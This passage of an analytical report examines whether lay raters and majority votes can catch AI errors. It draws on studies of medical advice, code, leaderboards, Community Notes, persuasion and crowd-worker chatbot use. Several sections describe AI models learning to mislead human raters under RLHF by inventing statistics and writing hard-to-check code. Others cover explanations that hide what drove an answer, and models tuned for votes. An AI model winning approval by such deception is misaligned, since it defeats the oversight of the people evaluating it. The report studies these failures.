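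The 87% probably overstates how many bad answers people missed, because the physicians who set the accuracy labels knew that an AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians rate answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been acceptable.

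*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a more recent survey, gives a better picture of lay raters. It showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about five common complaints, two accurate and one inaccurate for each complaint. The table shows how people judged the inaccurate answers.

| Complaint | Called it inaccurate | Undecided | Called it accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
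| Child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 42% | 23% | 36% |

A rule that required more than half of the raters to object would miss the bad advice on headache with visual disturbance and on chest pain, where a mistake could be among the most dangerous. But among raters who made a decision, more rejected than accepted each of the five inaccurate answers, and a clear majority accepted each of the ten accurate ones. No accurate answer drew objections from more than 30% of all raters, and a threshold of 35% would also have sorted all 15 answers correctly.

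That is more encouraging than the conclusion of Denecke and Gabarron, who stress that people did not consistently identify inaccurate advice. But the test was easier than ordinary use. An AI had written the wrong answers on request, and they may have been more obviously wrong than a chatbot's real mistakes. Participants also saw three answers to each complaint in a fixed order, so a bad one could stand out by contradicting the others. The researchers, rather than clinicians, decided which answers were accurate.

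Neither survey used natural errors from a current model. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) came closer by using answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 patients' questions. Five physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT's answers for accuracy, completeness and advice about urgency. Ten lay people rated all three models about equally well. This is weak evidence that the lay raters missed anything, because the researchers asked them about trust, clarity and usefulness, not accuracy.

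Even so, the more accurate and complete the physicians found ChatGPT's answers, the harder the lay raters tended to find them to understand. A developer who chose the answers that lay raters found clearest might therefore reject some that physicians would rate as more accurate and complete.

### Code

There is much less evidence on whether lay people can find errors in code. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings of programmers' change notes, code summaries and the readability of code. Nine computer science students rating readability had an agreement score of only 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For 45% to 50% of the change notes, six volunteers' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

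Those ratings concern clarity and completeness, on which reasonable people can differ, and there was no expert verdict to compare them with. They don't measure how many bugs people miss. Unlike medical advice, software can be tested by a lay user, who can run a program and see whether it does what they asked. This would not reveal a security hole or a failure that occurs only in rare conditions.

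### Which errors can a lay reader see?

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider what a reader needs in order to notice each kind of error. The last column of the table is a judgment based on uneven evidence, not a measured rate.

| Kind of error | What a reader needs | Prospects for a lay crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled or clumsy wording | The text itself | Good |
| Claim that clashes with common knowledge | General knowledge | Good |
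| Contradiction | Both statements in view | Good |
| Obscure but checkable fact | A search, and time for it | Fair |
| Mistranslation | The original, and the ability to read it | Poor if the text reads well |
| Specialist error | Training in the subject | Poor, except on familiar topics |
| Omission | Knowledge of what a full answer contains | Poor |
| Faulty reasoning in a plausible explanation | A way to test the reasoning | Probably poor, but little tested |

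Changing the task can change which row an error belongs in. For example, the raters who checked Gemini's sentences for Google DeepMind could search the web, which lets non-experts check some facts that would otherwise require a specialist.

Omissions are harder to catch by looking things up because there is no suspicious sentence to check. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) gives the example of an answer that describes a drug's benefits correctly but leaves out a dangerous interaction. A false statement may at least contradict something else a patient has read.

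Length alone may also make an answer seem complete. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that people often judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians', and that the AI answers tended to be longer.

Even specialists may notice different gaps. In one case from *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, a clinician and an AI judge both called an answer incomplete. The clinician said it lacked a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the AI judge cited missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A vote on whether the answer is complete would hide that difference.

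Faulty reasoning is hard to see when the written explanation is not what produced the answer. Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude multiple-choice medical questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. In these cases, ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A physician could recognise that the answer was wrong, but a lay reader would see only an orderly argument for it.

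Signs of care, such as citations, can mislead experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without advice from a language model. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% when it had one. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so those already persuaded may have been more likely to say it did. Lay readers, who are less able to evaluate a medical reference, could be at least as vulnerable.

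Polish has a similar effect on readers who can't check the substance. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with training in machine learning to rate research abstracts. They rated model-edited abstracts as clearer and more trustworthy than the human originals, though both described the same research. Their ratings were also affected by whether they thought an AI had been involved, which they could not reliably tell.

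As AI systems improve, the visible errors seem to disappear first. Fluency errors were already a small share of the major errors in the 2020 translations. In the medical answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude and Gemini, the physicians flagged an invented fact in only one of 450 ratings, but they found clear differences in completeness and in how urgently the answers told patients to seek care. If this pattern holds generally, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that most lay raters miss, and a majority vote will miss them more often than a single rater would.

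## What happens when systems are trained or ranked by lay approval?

After a model is trained on lay approval, most of its remaining errors can be ones that raters miss, even if the raters stay just as careful. Raters reject answers with flaws they notice, so training makes those flaws rarer. They approve an answer with a flaw they overlook as readily as a correct one, so training doesn't discourage that flaw. In RLHF, the reward model learns to favor the answers raters approve, including those with flaws they missed.

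Suppose a model makes two kinds of error, plain and subtle. Raters catch 80% of the plain errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Of the model's first 1,000 outputs, 100 contain a plain error, 100 contain a subtle error, and 800 are sound. Raters approve all the sound outputs, and each new model produces each kind of output in proportion to how many of that kind raters approved in the previous round.

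| Rounds of selection | Plain errors per 1,000 | Subtle errors per 1,000 | Miss rate of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 22 | 89 | 68% |
| 2 | 5 | 74 | 76% |
| 3 | 1 | 60 | 79% |

Users are much better off after three rounds, with 61 errors per thousand instead of 200. But raters now miss four errors in five, although their skill has not changed.

The rule behind the table is

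new share = old share × approval rate / average approval rate.

Subtle errors became rarer only because raters approved them less often than sound outputs. If raters also rejected 30% of the sound outputs, perhaps because those sounded less confident or were harder to read, they would approve subtle errors more often than sound outputs. Subtle errors would then increase to 157 per thousand after three rounds and 196 after five. The total number of errors would fall from 200 to 148 in the first two rounds and then climb back to 196 by the fifth, so a developer who stopped checking early would think the method worked. Something like this could happen in medicine, where lay readers in one survey approved GPT-3's inaccurate answers more often than doctors' answers.

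Majority voting widens the gap between how often plain and subtle errors are rejected. A majority of eleven independent raters would reject about 99% of the plain errors and 1% of the subtle ones. If the raters approved every sound output, 108 of every thousand outputs left after three rounds would contain subtle errors, compared with 60 when single raters decide.

Real training is less mechanical than this. A model that learns to avoid plain errors may pick up habits that prevent subtle ones too. It may also learn to turn plain errors into subtle ones by presenting them more convincingly.

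### Testing the effect on real raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models on two tasks and measured how well people judged the models' answers before and after that training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), and they had three minutes. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

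The 35 readers came from the freelance site Upwork and were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, so they knew more about the subject than lay raters would. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models: a task-specific one that learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and a general one that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard later known as LMArena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Raters in a pilot had typically written two or three simple tests, and this reward matched their verdicts almost as well as the raters matched each other.

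| Task and reward signal | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Miss rate, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The miss rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the questions does not explain the rise.

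Wen and colleagues did not test majority votes, but their results suggest that voting would have worked much less well after the task-specific training. If all the wrong answers were equally hard to judge and raters judged independently, a majority vote of 11 raters would have caught 73% of the wrong reading answers before the training and 15% after it. On programming, the share caught would have fallen from 93% to 56%.

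Reduced effort doesn't explain the decline. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from only ten people and was barely statistically significant.

The raters' comments suggest how the trained models won approval for wrong answers. In one reading question about open-access journals, the untrained model gave a vague argument for the wrong answer, and the trained model supported the same answer with invented statistics. Trained models also contradicted themselves less often. Their programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but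 only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the error easier to spot.

In a control experiment, models trained on the true answers instead of imitated approval improved in correctness and misled raters much less often. The imperfect reward is therefore a more likely cause of the misleading than reinforcement learning in general.

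### Was the reward too easy to fool?

The most serious objection is that the models usually lacked the information they needed during training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages to a small fraction of their length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. In a rerun, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

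So the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't detect whether it had. The model could get a higher reward almost only by arguing more persuasively. In the programming task, the experiment's code shortened roughly a third of the prompts and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reading reward with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, the newer model learned little. Its accuracy no longer fell while its reward rose, however. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they did not test the task-specific reward or the programming task.

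Wen's team said the restrictions were deliberate, since real raters can't check long documents either. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the passage from the reward model, but a weaker one for hiding it from the model that has to answer. The team should also have given this reason in the paper, which presents the training as standard practice.

The human results still stand, because people did approve more wrong answers after training. But the critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. When the model can find the correct answer and the reward can distinguish it from wrong ones, being right may be the easiest way to win approval. Lay raters judging specialist material often can't recognise the correct answer, so the same may not apply to them. Neither experiment directly tested the case most relevant to supervising advanced AI, in which the model can find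 the right answer but the rater can't check it.

### What leaderboard votes reward

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes and doesn't instruct the voters to look for errors. The site converts their choices into scores on the scale used for chess players, where the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)).

Claude Fable 5 led the overall ranking in early September 2026 with 1,507 points, while the model in 22nd place had 1,480, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. By the formula, the leader would win about 54% of the votes between the two, excluding ties. When differences are this small, a slight advantage in tone or layout can move a model many places without any change in its accuracy. IT之家 cautions that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences, not tested ability.

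The site's operators found in 2024 that voters favoured longer answers and, to a lesser degree, answers with headings, bold text and lists. They introduced a correction that estimates how much each of these features affects votes, then ranks models as if their answers had the same length and formatting. This removes an obvious bias, but it can't correct for features that nobody measures, such as a confident tone or an invented figure. It may also penalise models whose answers are longer because they are more complete.

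A dispute in April 2025 showed how much room there was to optimise models for votes. Meta took second place on a leaderboard based on users' votes with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but the version it released ranked far lower. The leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its replies were often long, chatty and full of emoji.

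Later that month, researchers from Cohere and several universities objected that large companies could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best result. They counted 27 versions that Meta had tested before the Llama 4 launch. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could submit more models for testing.

Choosing the top scorer among 27 versions inflates its score even if all of them are equally good. If each version's score had a margin of error of about 5 points, like the current leader's, the luckiest version would score about 5 points too high on average. Only 3 points separated first place from third in September 2026. This inflation fades as more votes arrive. But if the chosen version won because it flatters voters most, its advantage would last, because it was selected for voter approval.

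This evidence doesn't show that voters prefer wrong answers. When Chandna's team trained a model on a general reward learned from human preferences and gave it the full passages, it became more accurate. Wen and colleagues are more pessimistic, noting that such votes often come from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each. Both could be right if voters reward accuracy when they can see it and otherwise reward presentation.

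The commercial stakes have grown since the dispute. Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

### Notes that need approval from both sides

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, asks lay people to judge something closer to error. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

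Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the formula. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous this user is, and fᵤ × fₙ measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The note's score is iₙ, its appeal after the formula has accounted for viewpoint. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), X's basic rule is to publish a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

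The X formula can rank notes differently from a majority vote. Suppose 70 raters lean one way politically and 30 lean the other. One note is approved by 95% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, or about 70% overall. Another is approved by 65% of each group. A majority vote would pass both notes and rank the first higher. The X formula attributes most of the first note's support to viewpoint. Halfway between the two groups, approval would be about 53% for the first note and 65% for the second, so the formula ranks the second higher.

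This rule guards against mistakes that one political camp shares, which a majority vote would amplify whenever that camp is larger. It doesn't help when both camps make the same mistake, as they might with a false but plausible figure about battery chemistry. *Community Notes* (2025) also reports the criticism that the rule can hold back true notes on divisive subjects.

X began accepting AI-written notes in September 2025. Early on, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. By June 2026 a single system, X's own Community Writer, wrote 52% of them, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs Community Writer.

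Approval shapes the Community Writer's output at almost every stage. One of its two writing models was trained on data about which notes people had found helpful. The system drafts up to three notes with each model and keeps the one that another model predicts will do best. Further filters reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval or that resemble recent failures. Once raters can see a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and may delete it after as few as three ratings if they look bad. This makes better use of raters' time, since a rating on one of its notes has a 29% chance of contributing to a published note, compared with 17% for a rating on a note by the top human writers.

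Li and colleagues had warned in 2025 that this kind of optimisation could produce polished notes that persuade people of false things, a risk they called "helpfulness hacking". Three members of X's team co-wrote that paper and later helped to write the account of the Community Writer. Their system has some protection, since it searches the web and one of its filters compares images of the cited pages with the post, for instance to confirm that a source contains the original of a misused photograph.

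Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings, not by whether the notes are true. They cite a 2024 finding that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers. They also take the lack of a competing human note on many posts as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's version. It could equally mean that nobody noticed a problem or had time to write another note.

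*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the best outside comparison. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters of all political leanings rated the AI notes more favourably. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and smallest on the right.

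In explaining their ratings, raters praised the sources of the AI notes more often than those of the human notes (58% against 51%) and called the AI notes biased or argumentative less often (15% against 22%). But when raters were critical, they marked the AI notes as incorrect about as often as the human ones (24% against 23%). Raters therefore favored the AI notes for their sourcing and tone, not their correctness. The two groups may still differ in correctness, since raters may have missed errors in either one.

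Independent ratings of news outlets also put the AI's sources somewhat higher for credibility and factual reporting, although Li and Bakker could match only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human writers' links to a rating. A credible source can still fail to support the note that cites it, and the study did not have experts check the notes. The AI writer was also not trained on past ratings, so the study can't show how such training affects accuracy.

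Any weakness could become more serious when influence over the notes is concentrated. Indicator reports that this influence has moved to a small group of hobbyists and researchers who run bots. When thousands of human writers make unrelated mistakes, each mistake affects only a few posts, but one that the Community Writer tends to make, and that raters on both sides tend to overlook, could recur across half the notes on the platform.

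### Does persuasion come at the cost of accuracy?

Training or ranking models by lay approval is more dangerous if the models are persuasive, and current ones persuade people better than skilled humans do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about British policy questions, and participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after.

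Compared with a non-political chat, AI shifted people's attitudes by about 14 points, while elite debaters shifted them by about 8. The debaters included four world champions and were paid to prepare for the topics. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. In another experiment, AI increased the amount people donated to charity from a £1 bonus by over three times as much as professional fundraisers did. The effects on attitudes mostly faded, with an initial shift of 13 points shrinking to 2 in a follow-up survey five to ten months later.

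The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the debaters made about three before coaching and between four and five after. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so someone checking all 37 claims would have had about 23 seconds for each, including time to read and reply.

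Listeners hardly noticed false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were linked to the feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones were. Software did the fact-checking, and its mistakes would weaken any real correlation, but they probably wouldn't reduce a strong one to almost nothing.

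This shows that inaccuracy did little to reduce persuasion, but it doesn't show that inaccuracy increased it. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims, but that comparison covers only 13 groups of conversations. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so a model can evidently be both persuasive and accurate.

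An earlier study led by Hackenburg, published in Science in 2025, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. One plausible reason is that a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of accurate ones. If listeners don't penalise inaccurate claims, training on their approval won't discourage the model from making them.

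The people in these conversations knew they were there to discuss an issue, and nobody asked them to look for errors. Someone paid to check the same claims, with a search engine and no time limit, would surely catch more errors. But many of the votes used to train and rank AI systems come from people who read a fluent answer once and say whether they liked it. Their position is much closer to that of the listeners than to that of a paid checker.

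## Does it matter who is in the crowd?

Readers usually do little better than chance at recognising machine-written text, but some people are very good at it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), a majority vote among five such people misjudged one of 300 articles.

Half of the articles were short non-fiction pieces from eight American publications, including National Geographic and the New York Times. The researchers had a chatbot write a counterpart to each one from its title and subtitle. They hired readers through Upwork and paid them $2 per article to give a verdict and explain it in a paragraph. The readers never learned which articles they had got wrong.

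Five people with varied backgrounds judged the first 60 articles. Four of them either never used chatbots or used them only for tasks other than writing. They caught 57% of the machine articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones, so they were practically guessing. The fifth edited chatbot text every day and was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well. On average, the five experienced users caught 93% of the machine articles and flagged 3% of the human ones.

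The researchers chose the four newcomers for their experience, not their scores, so their success is good evidence that such people can be found on purpose. The source of their skill is less clear. They used chatbots for work like editing and copywriting, and some of their skill may come from years of close reading.

The five looked mainly at style. They mentioned vocabulary, such as "testament" or "crucial", in about 53% of their explanations, and sentence structure, such as constant lists of three, in 36%. The four weaker readers also looked at style, but they wrongly treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true.

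| Machine articles (30 of each) | Catch rates of the five readers | Catch rate of their majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% to 97% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% to 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 87% to 100% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 17% to 100% | 97% |
| o1-pro, disguised | 0% to 100% | 100% |

The vote never flagged a human article. For the disguised articles, the researchers paid the five readers to list the clues they used, then told o1-pro to avoid them. One reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and so missed most of the ordinary o1-pro articles and all 30 disguised ones. The vote still worked because the other four relied on different clues. One noticed names (an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles), and another checked whether the quotations sounded natural.

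The newest model in the experiment dates from December 2024, so these results don't show how well the same readers would do today. The experiment also tested only whether readers could tell AI-written articles from human-written ones. Russell and colleagues did not check the articles for factual errors, and the readers seldom used accuracy as a clue.

### Are frequent users still non-experts?

These readers had no training in detection and no special knowledge of the articles' subjects, so they were lay raters by the usual definition. But unlike most people, they got daily practice with machine text. Using chatbots for other things doesn't seem to be enough, since some of the readers who were guessing did that too.

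Such people could help a crowd even if they were a minority. Suppose one reader in five had their skill and the rest were like the four weaker readers. If all the articles were equally hard and readers judged independently, a majority vote of 11 readers would catch about 84% of the machine articles and wrongly flag about 30% of the human ones. Without the skilled readers, it would catch about 67% and wrongly flag 55%. The gain depends on the weaker readers making different mistakes. If many of them distrust the same fancy words, they could outvote the skilled minority. Asking only five skilled readers would be simpler.

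Outside experiments, an average rating can easily hide the suspicions of a few readers. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Half of one book's critical reviews said that AI had written it, yet it kept a rating of 4.1 stars. Reviewers voiced this suspicion in 35% of critical reviews of books about generative AI, and in less than 6% for every other category. Readers of books about generative AI may be better at recognising chatbot text, but those books may also contain more of it, or their subject may make readers more likely to suspect it. Dibia could not establish which books AI had written.

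### What training and selection buy

Few raters edit chatbot text for a living, so a company that wants better raters would probably have to train them. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested such training on 32 US government intelligence analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute session on the flaws of AI images, and then judged 40 more. The images came from the same pool as those in Kamali's earlier public experiment. Before the training, the analysts were right 72% of the time, about the same as the public, so their profession gave them no visible advantage.

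The paper reports that the training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, mainly because the analysts got better at recognising real photographs. That would be unusual. According to the paper's review of earlier work, one course raised people's accuracy on AI faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

However, the paper's calculation does not measure the effect of the training. Half the analysts judged image set A before the training and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. The reported effect is the difference between the two groups' improvements. Since both groups had the same training, subtracting one improvement from the other cancels the training's effect. The remaining difference mostly reflects the images, because set B seems to have been harder, which lowered the first group's measured improvement and raised the second's.

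| Change in accuracy after training, in points | A then B | B then A | Difference (the reported effect) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | +1 | +10 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Real photographs | −4 | +10 | 14 | 3 |
| AI images | +6 | +10 | 4 | 8 |

The average is a better estimate because the sets' unequal difficulty cancels out. It suggests that accuracy rose by five or six points, mostly on AI images. Other results in the paper are consistent with this. Analysts with no forensic experience improved by 9 points, those with less than a year by 5, and those with more than a year by 2, which also averages 5.5. After the session, the analysts leaned slightly more towards answering "AI-generated", whereas a gain mostly on real photographs would have pushed them the other way.

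The analysts' ability to separate the two kinds of image improved significantly, so the training session probably helped. But there was no untrained group for comparison, so we can't rule out that some of the gain came from practice.

Selecting people with a relevant talent may work better than training alone. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared super-recognisers with people of ordinary face-recognition ability. Some people in each group first trained for about five minutes, seeing examples of telltale flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and judging ten practice faces with feedback.

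| Group | AI faces caught, untrained | AI faces caught, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 31% | 51% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% |

Without training, ordinary participants did worse than chance, flagging real faces more often than fake ones. Training helped them as much as it helped super-recognisers, but only brought them up to chance. Trained super-recognisers did clearly better, flagging roughly 36% of real faces and 64% of fakes. If the faces were equally hard and the raters independent, a majority vote among 11 trained super-recognisers would flag about 18% of real faces and 83% of fakes. A vote among 11 trained ordinary participants would still be close to chance.

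Pay may matter less than either. In Gray's experiment, one group of ordinary participants earned £3 and another volunteered. The volunteers took longer over each face, 2.3 seconds against 1.6, but both groups caught about 30% of the fakes. Neither group earned more for correct answers, so this doesn't test whether bonuses help. A bonus can make people look harder without teaching them what to look for. In the RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters did earn more for correct judgments, but the models still misled them more often after RLHF training.

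There is little good evidence on fatigue. The 2026 news study reported signs of it but had limited data. The analysts began their second batch of images about an hour into the session and still improved, although the training may have hidden some fatigue.

### Do the gains outlast the generator?

Both courses taught people to look for particular flaws, and a new generator may not produce them. Neither Kamali's team nor Gray's tested people on a generator that came out after the training. The analysts' examples and test images came from the same 2024 generators, and the researchers did not retest the analysts.

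Russell's readers come closest to such a test, because o1-pro appeared while the experiment was under way. Four of the five recognised its articles about as well as those from older models. The fifth caught 93% of paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of o1-pro's. Another reader, who relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, did worse on articles by Claude, catching 80% and wrongly flagging 30% of the human ones. A reader who relies on one clue can therefore fail when a new model appears. A panel whose members use different clues is safer, unless a new model removes several of those clues at once.

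The evidence on faces is harder to interpret. In an earlier study, untrained super-recognisers did better than chance on faces from the generator StyleGAN2. When Gray and colleagues tested untrained super-recognisers on faces from its successor, StyleGAN3, they did no better than chance, and Gray and colleagues conclude that the technology has become more convincing. But Kamali and colleagues mention another experiment in which the StyleGAN3 faces had more obvious flaws than the StyleGAN2 faces. The faces researchers choose may matter as much as the version of the software.

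A company that trains its raters should therefore expect to repeat the training and check it against new examples. This is feasible for origin detection, since anyone can generate new fakes with known labels. It is harder for errors in specialist answers, because someone has to find the errors before raters can be trained or tested on them.

### Is the crowd still made of people?

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found that workers who often used ChatGPT were about 19 percentage points more likely than others to use a chatbot for the study's task. A company that recruits frequent users for their skill at spotting flaws may therefore get a chatbot's assessments instead of theirs.

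Researchers first measured chatbot use among crowd workers within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a chatbot. A larger team found a similar share, about a third, on Prolific that July. In a follow-up with 720 people, asking them directly not to use a chatbot and showing the text as an image reduced the estimated share who used one from 28% to 16%. Workers' own answers were unreliable. Of 31 people who had almost certainly used a chatbot, only 11 admitted it.

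Since then the platforms have diverged. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and looked for suspicious typing and pasting. They suspected chatbot use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, even though every participant had an approval rating above 98%. A polite request to avoid AI seemed to be enough on Prolific, where they found no chatbot use among 50 people who received it. On Mechanical Turk they blocked copying and pasting, and answer quality fell.

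These estimates rest on indirect signs, which can mislead. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some were probably consulting a chatbot, but people also copy and paste for innocent reasons.

A worker may also leave the whole task to software. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of quality checks in 6,000 trials. The checks included logic puzzles and questions meant to expose a machine by asking it to do things that people can't. This shows that such software can pass the checks, but it isn't evidence that many workers use it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger, though one of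 them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

A study that Prolific paid for also found little sign of automated respondents outside Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests old-fashioned scripts more than modern chatbots. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

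The best evidence comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), in which Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave 12 tests to AI agents and to 211 people in person. They kept the five tests that many of the commercial agents failed but very few of the people did. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of these five. On the online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly different from the in-person rate, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests evaded them, but each survey cost it over $6 to complete and paid $1.

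The answer depends heavily on where the raters come from. Most of the recent crowds in deepfake and fact-checking experiments came from Prolific, which is reassuring. The 2021 news study by Allen and colleagues recruited on Mechanical Turk before ChatGPT existed, and recruiting the same way today might yield a very different crowd.

Some apparent bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in survey income, in which workers abroad who speak little English buy other people's account numbers. Such workers lower the quality of a crowd, but extra raters can outvote those who click at random because their mistakes are scattered. Workers who copy a chatbot are a bigger problem because they tend to make the same mistakes.

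### How a shared chatbot shrinks a crowd

Suppose 101 people check an answer that contains a flaw, and 60% of people would notice the flaw unaided. Some of them instead paste the answer into the same chatbot and submit its verdict, and the chatbot misses the flaw.

| Raters who copy the chatbot | Chance that the majority catches the flaw | Independent raters that the crowd is worth |
|---|---|---|
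| 0 | 98% | 101 |
| 10 | 81% | 53 |
| 20 | 33% | 21 |
| 40 | under 0.1% | 6 |
| 80 | 0% | 1.6 |

The last column uses the formula for effective crowd size and assumes that the chatbot is wrong as often as an unaided rater. With 40 copiers, the other 61 people still judge for themselves, but they almost never change the result. The crowd therefore catches almost exactly the flaws that the chatbot catches, and the 101 opinions the company pays for are together about as accurate as one rater's.

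The chatbot's one opinion may be better than the crowd's. A large crowd almost never catches a flaw that only 40% of people notice, so copying a chatbot that catches most such flaws would be a large improvement. But the company could have asked the chatbot itself for much less money, and it would then know that it had a single judgment. In a 95-to-6 vote, 90 of the votes may be copies of one verdict, which would make the result much weaker evidence than it appears.

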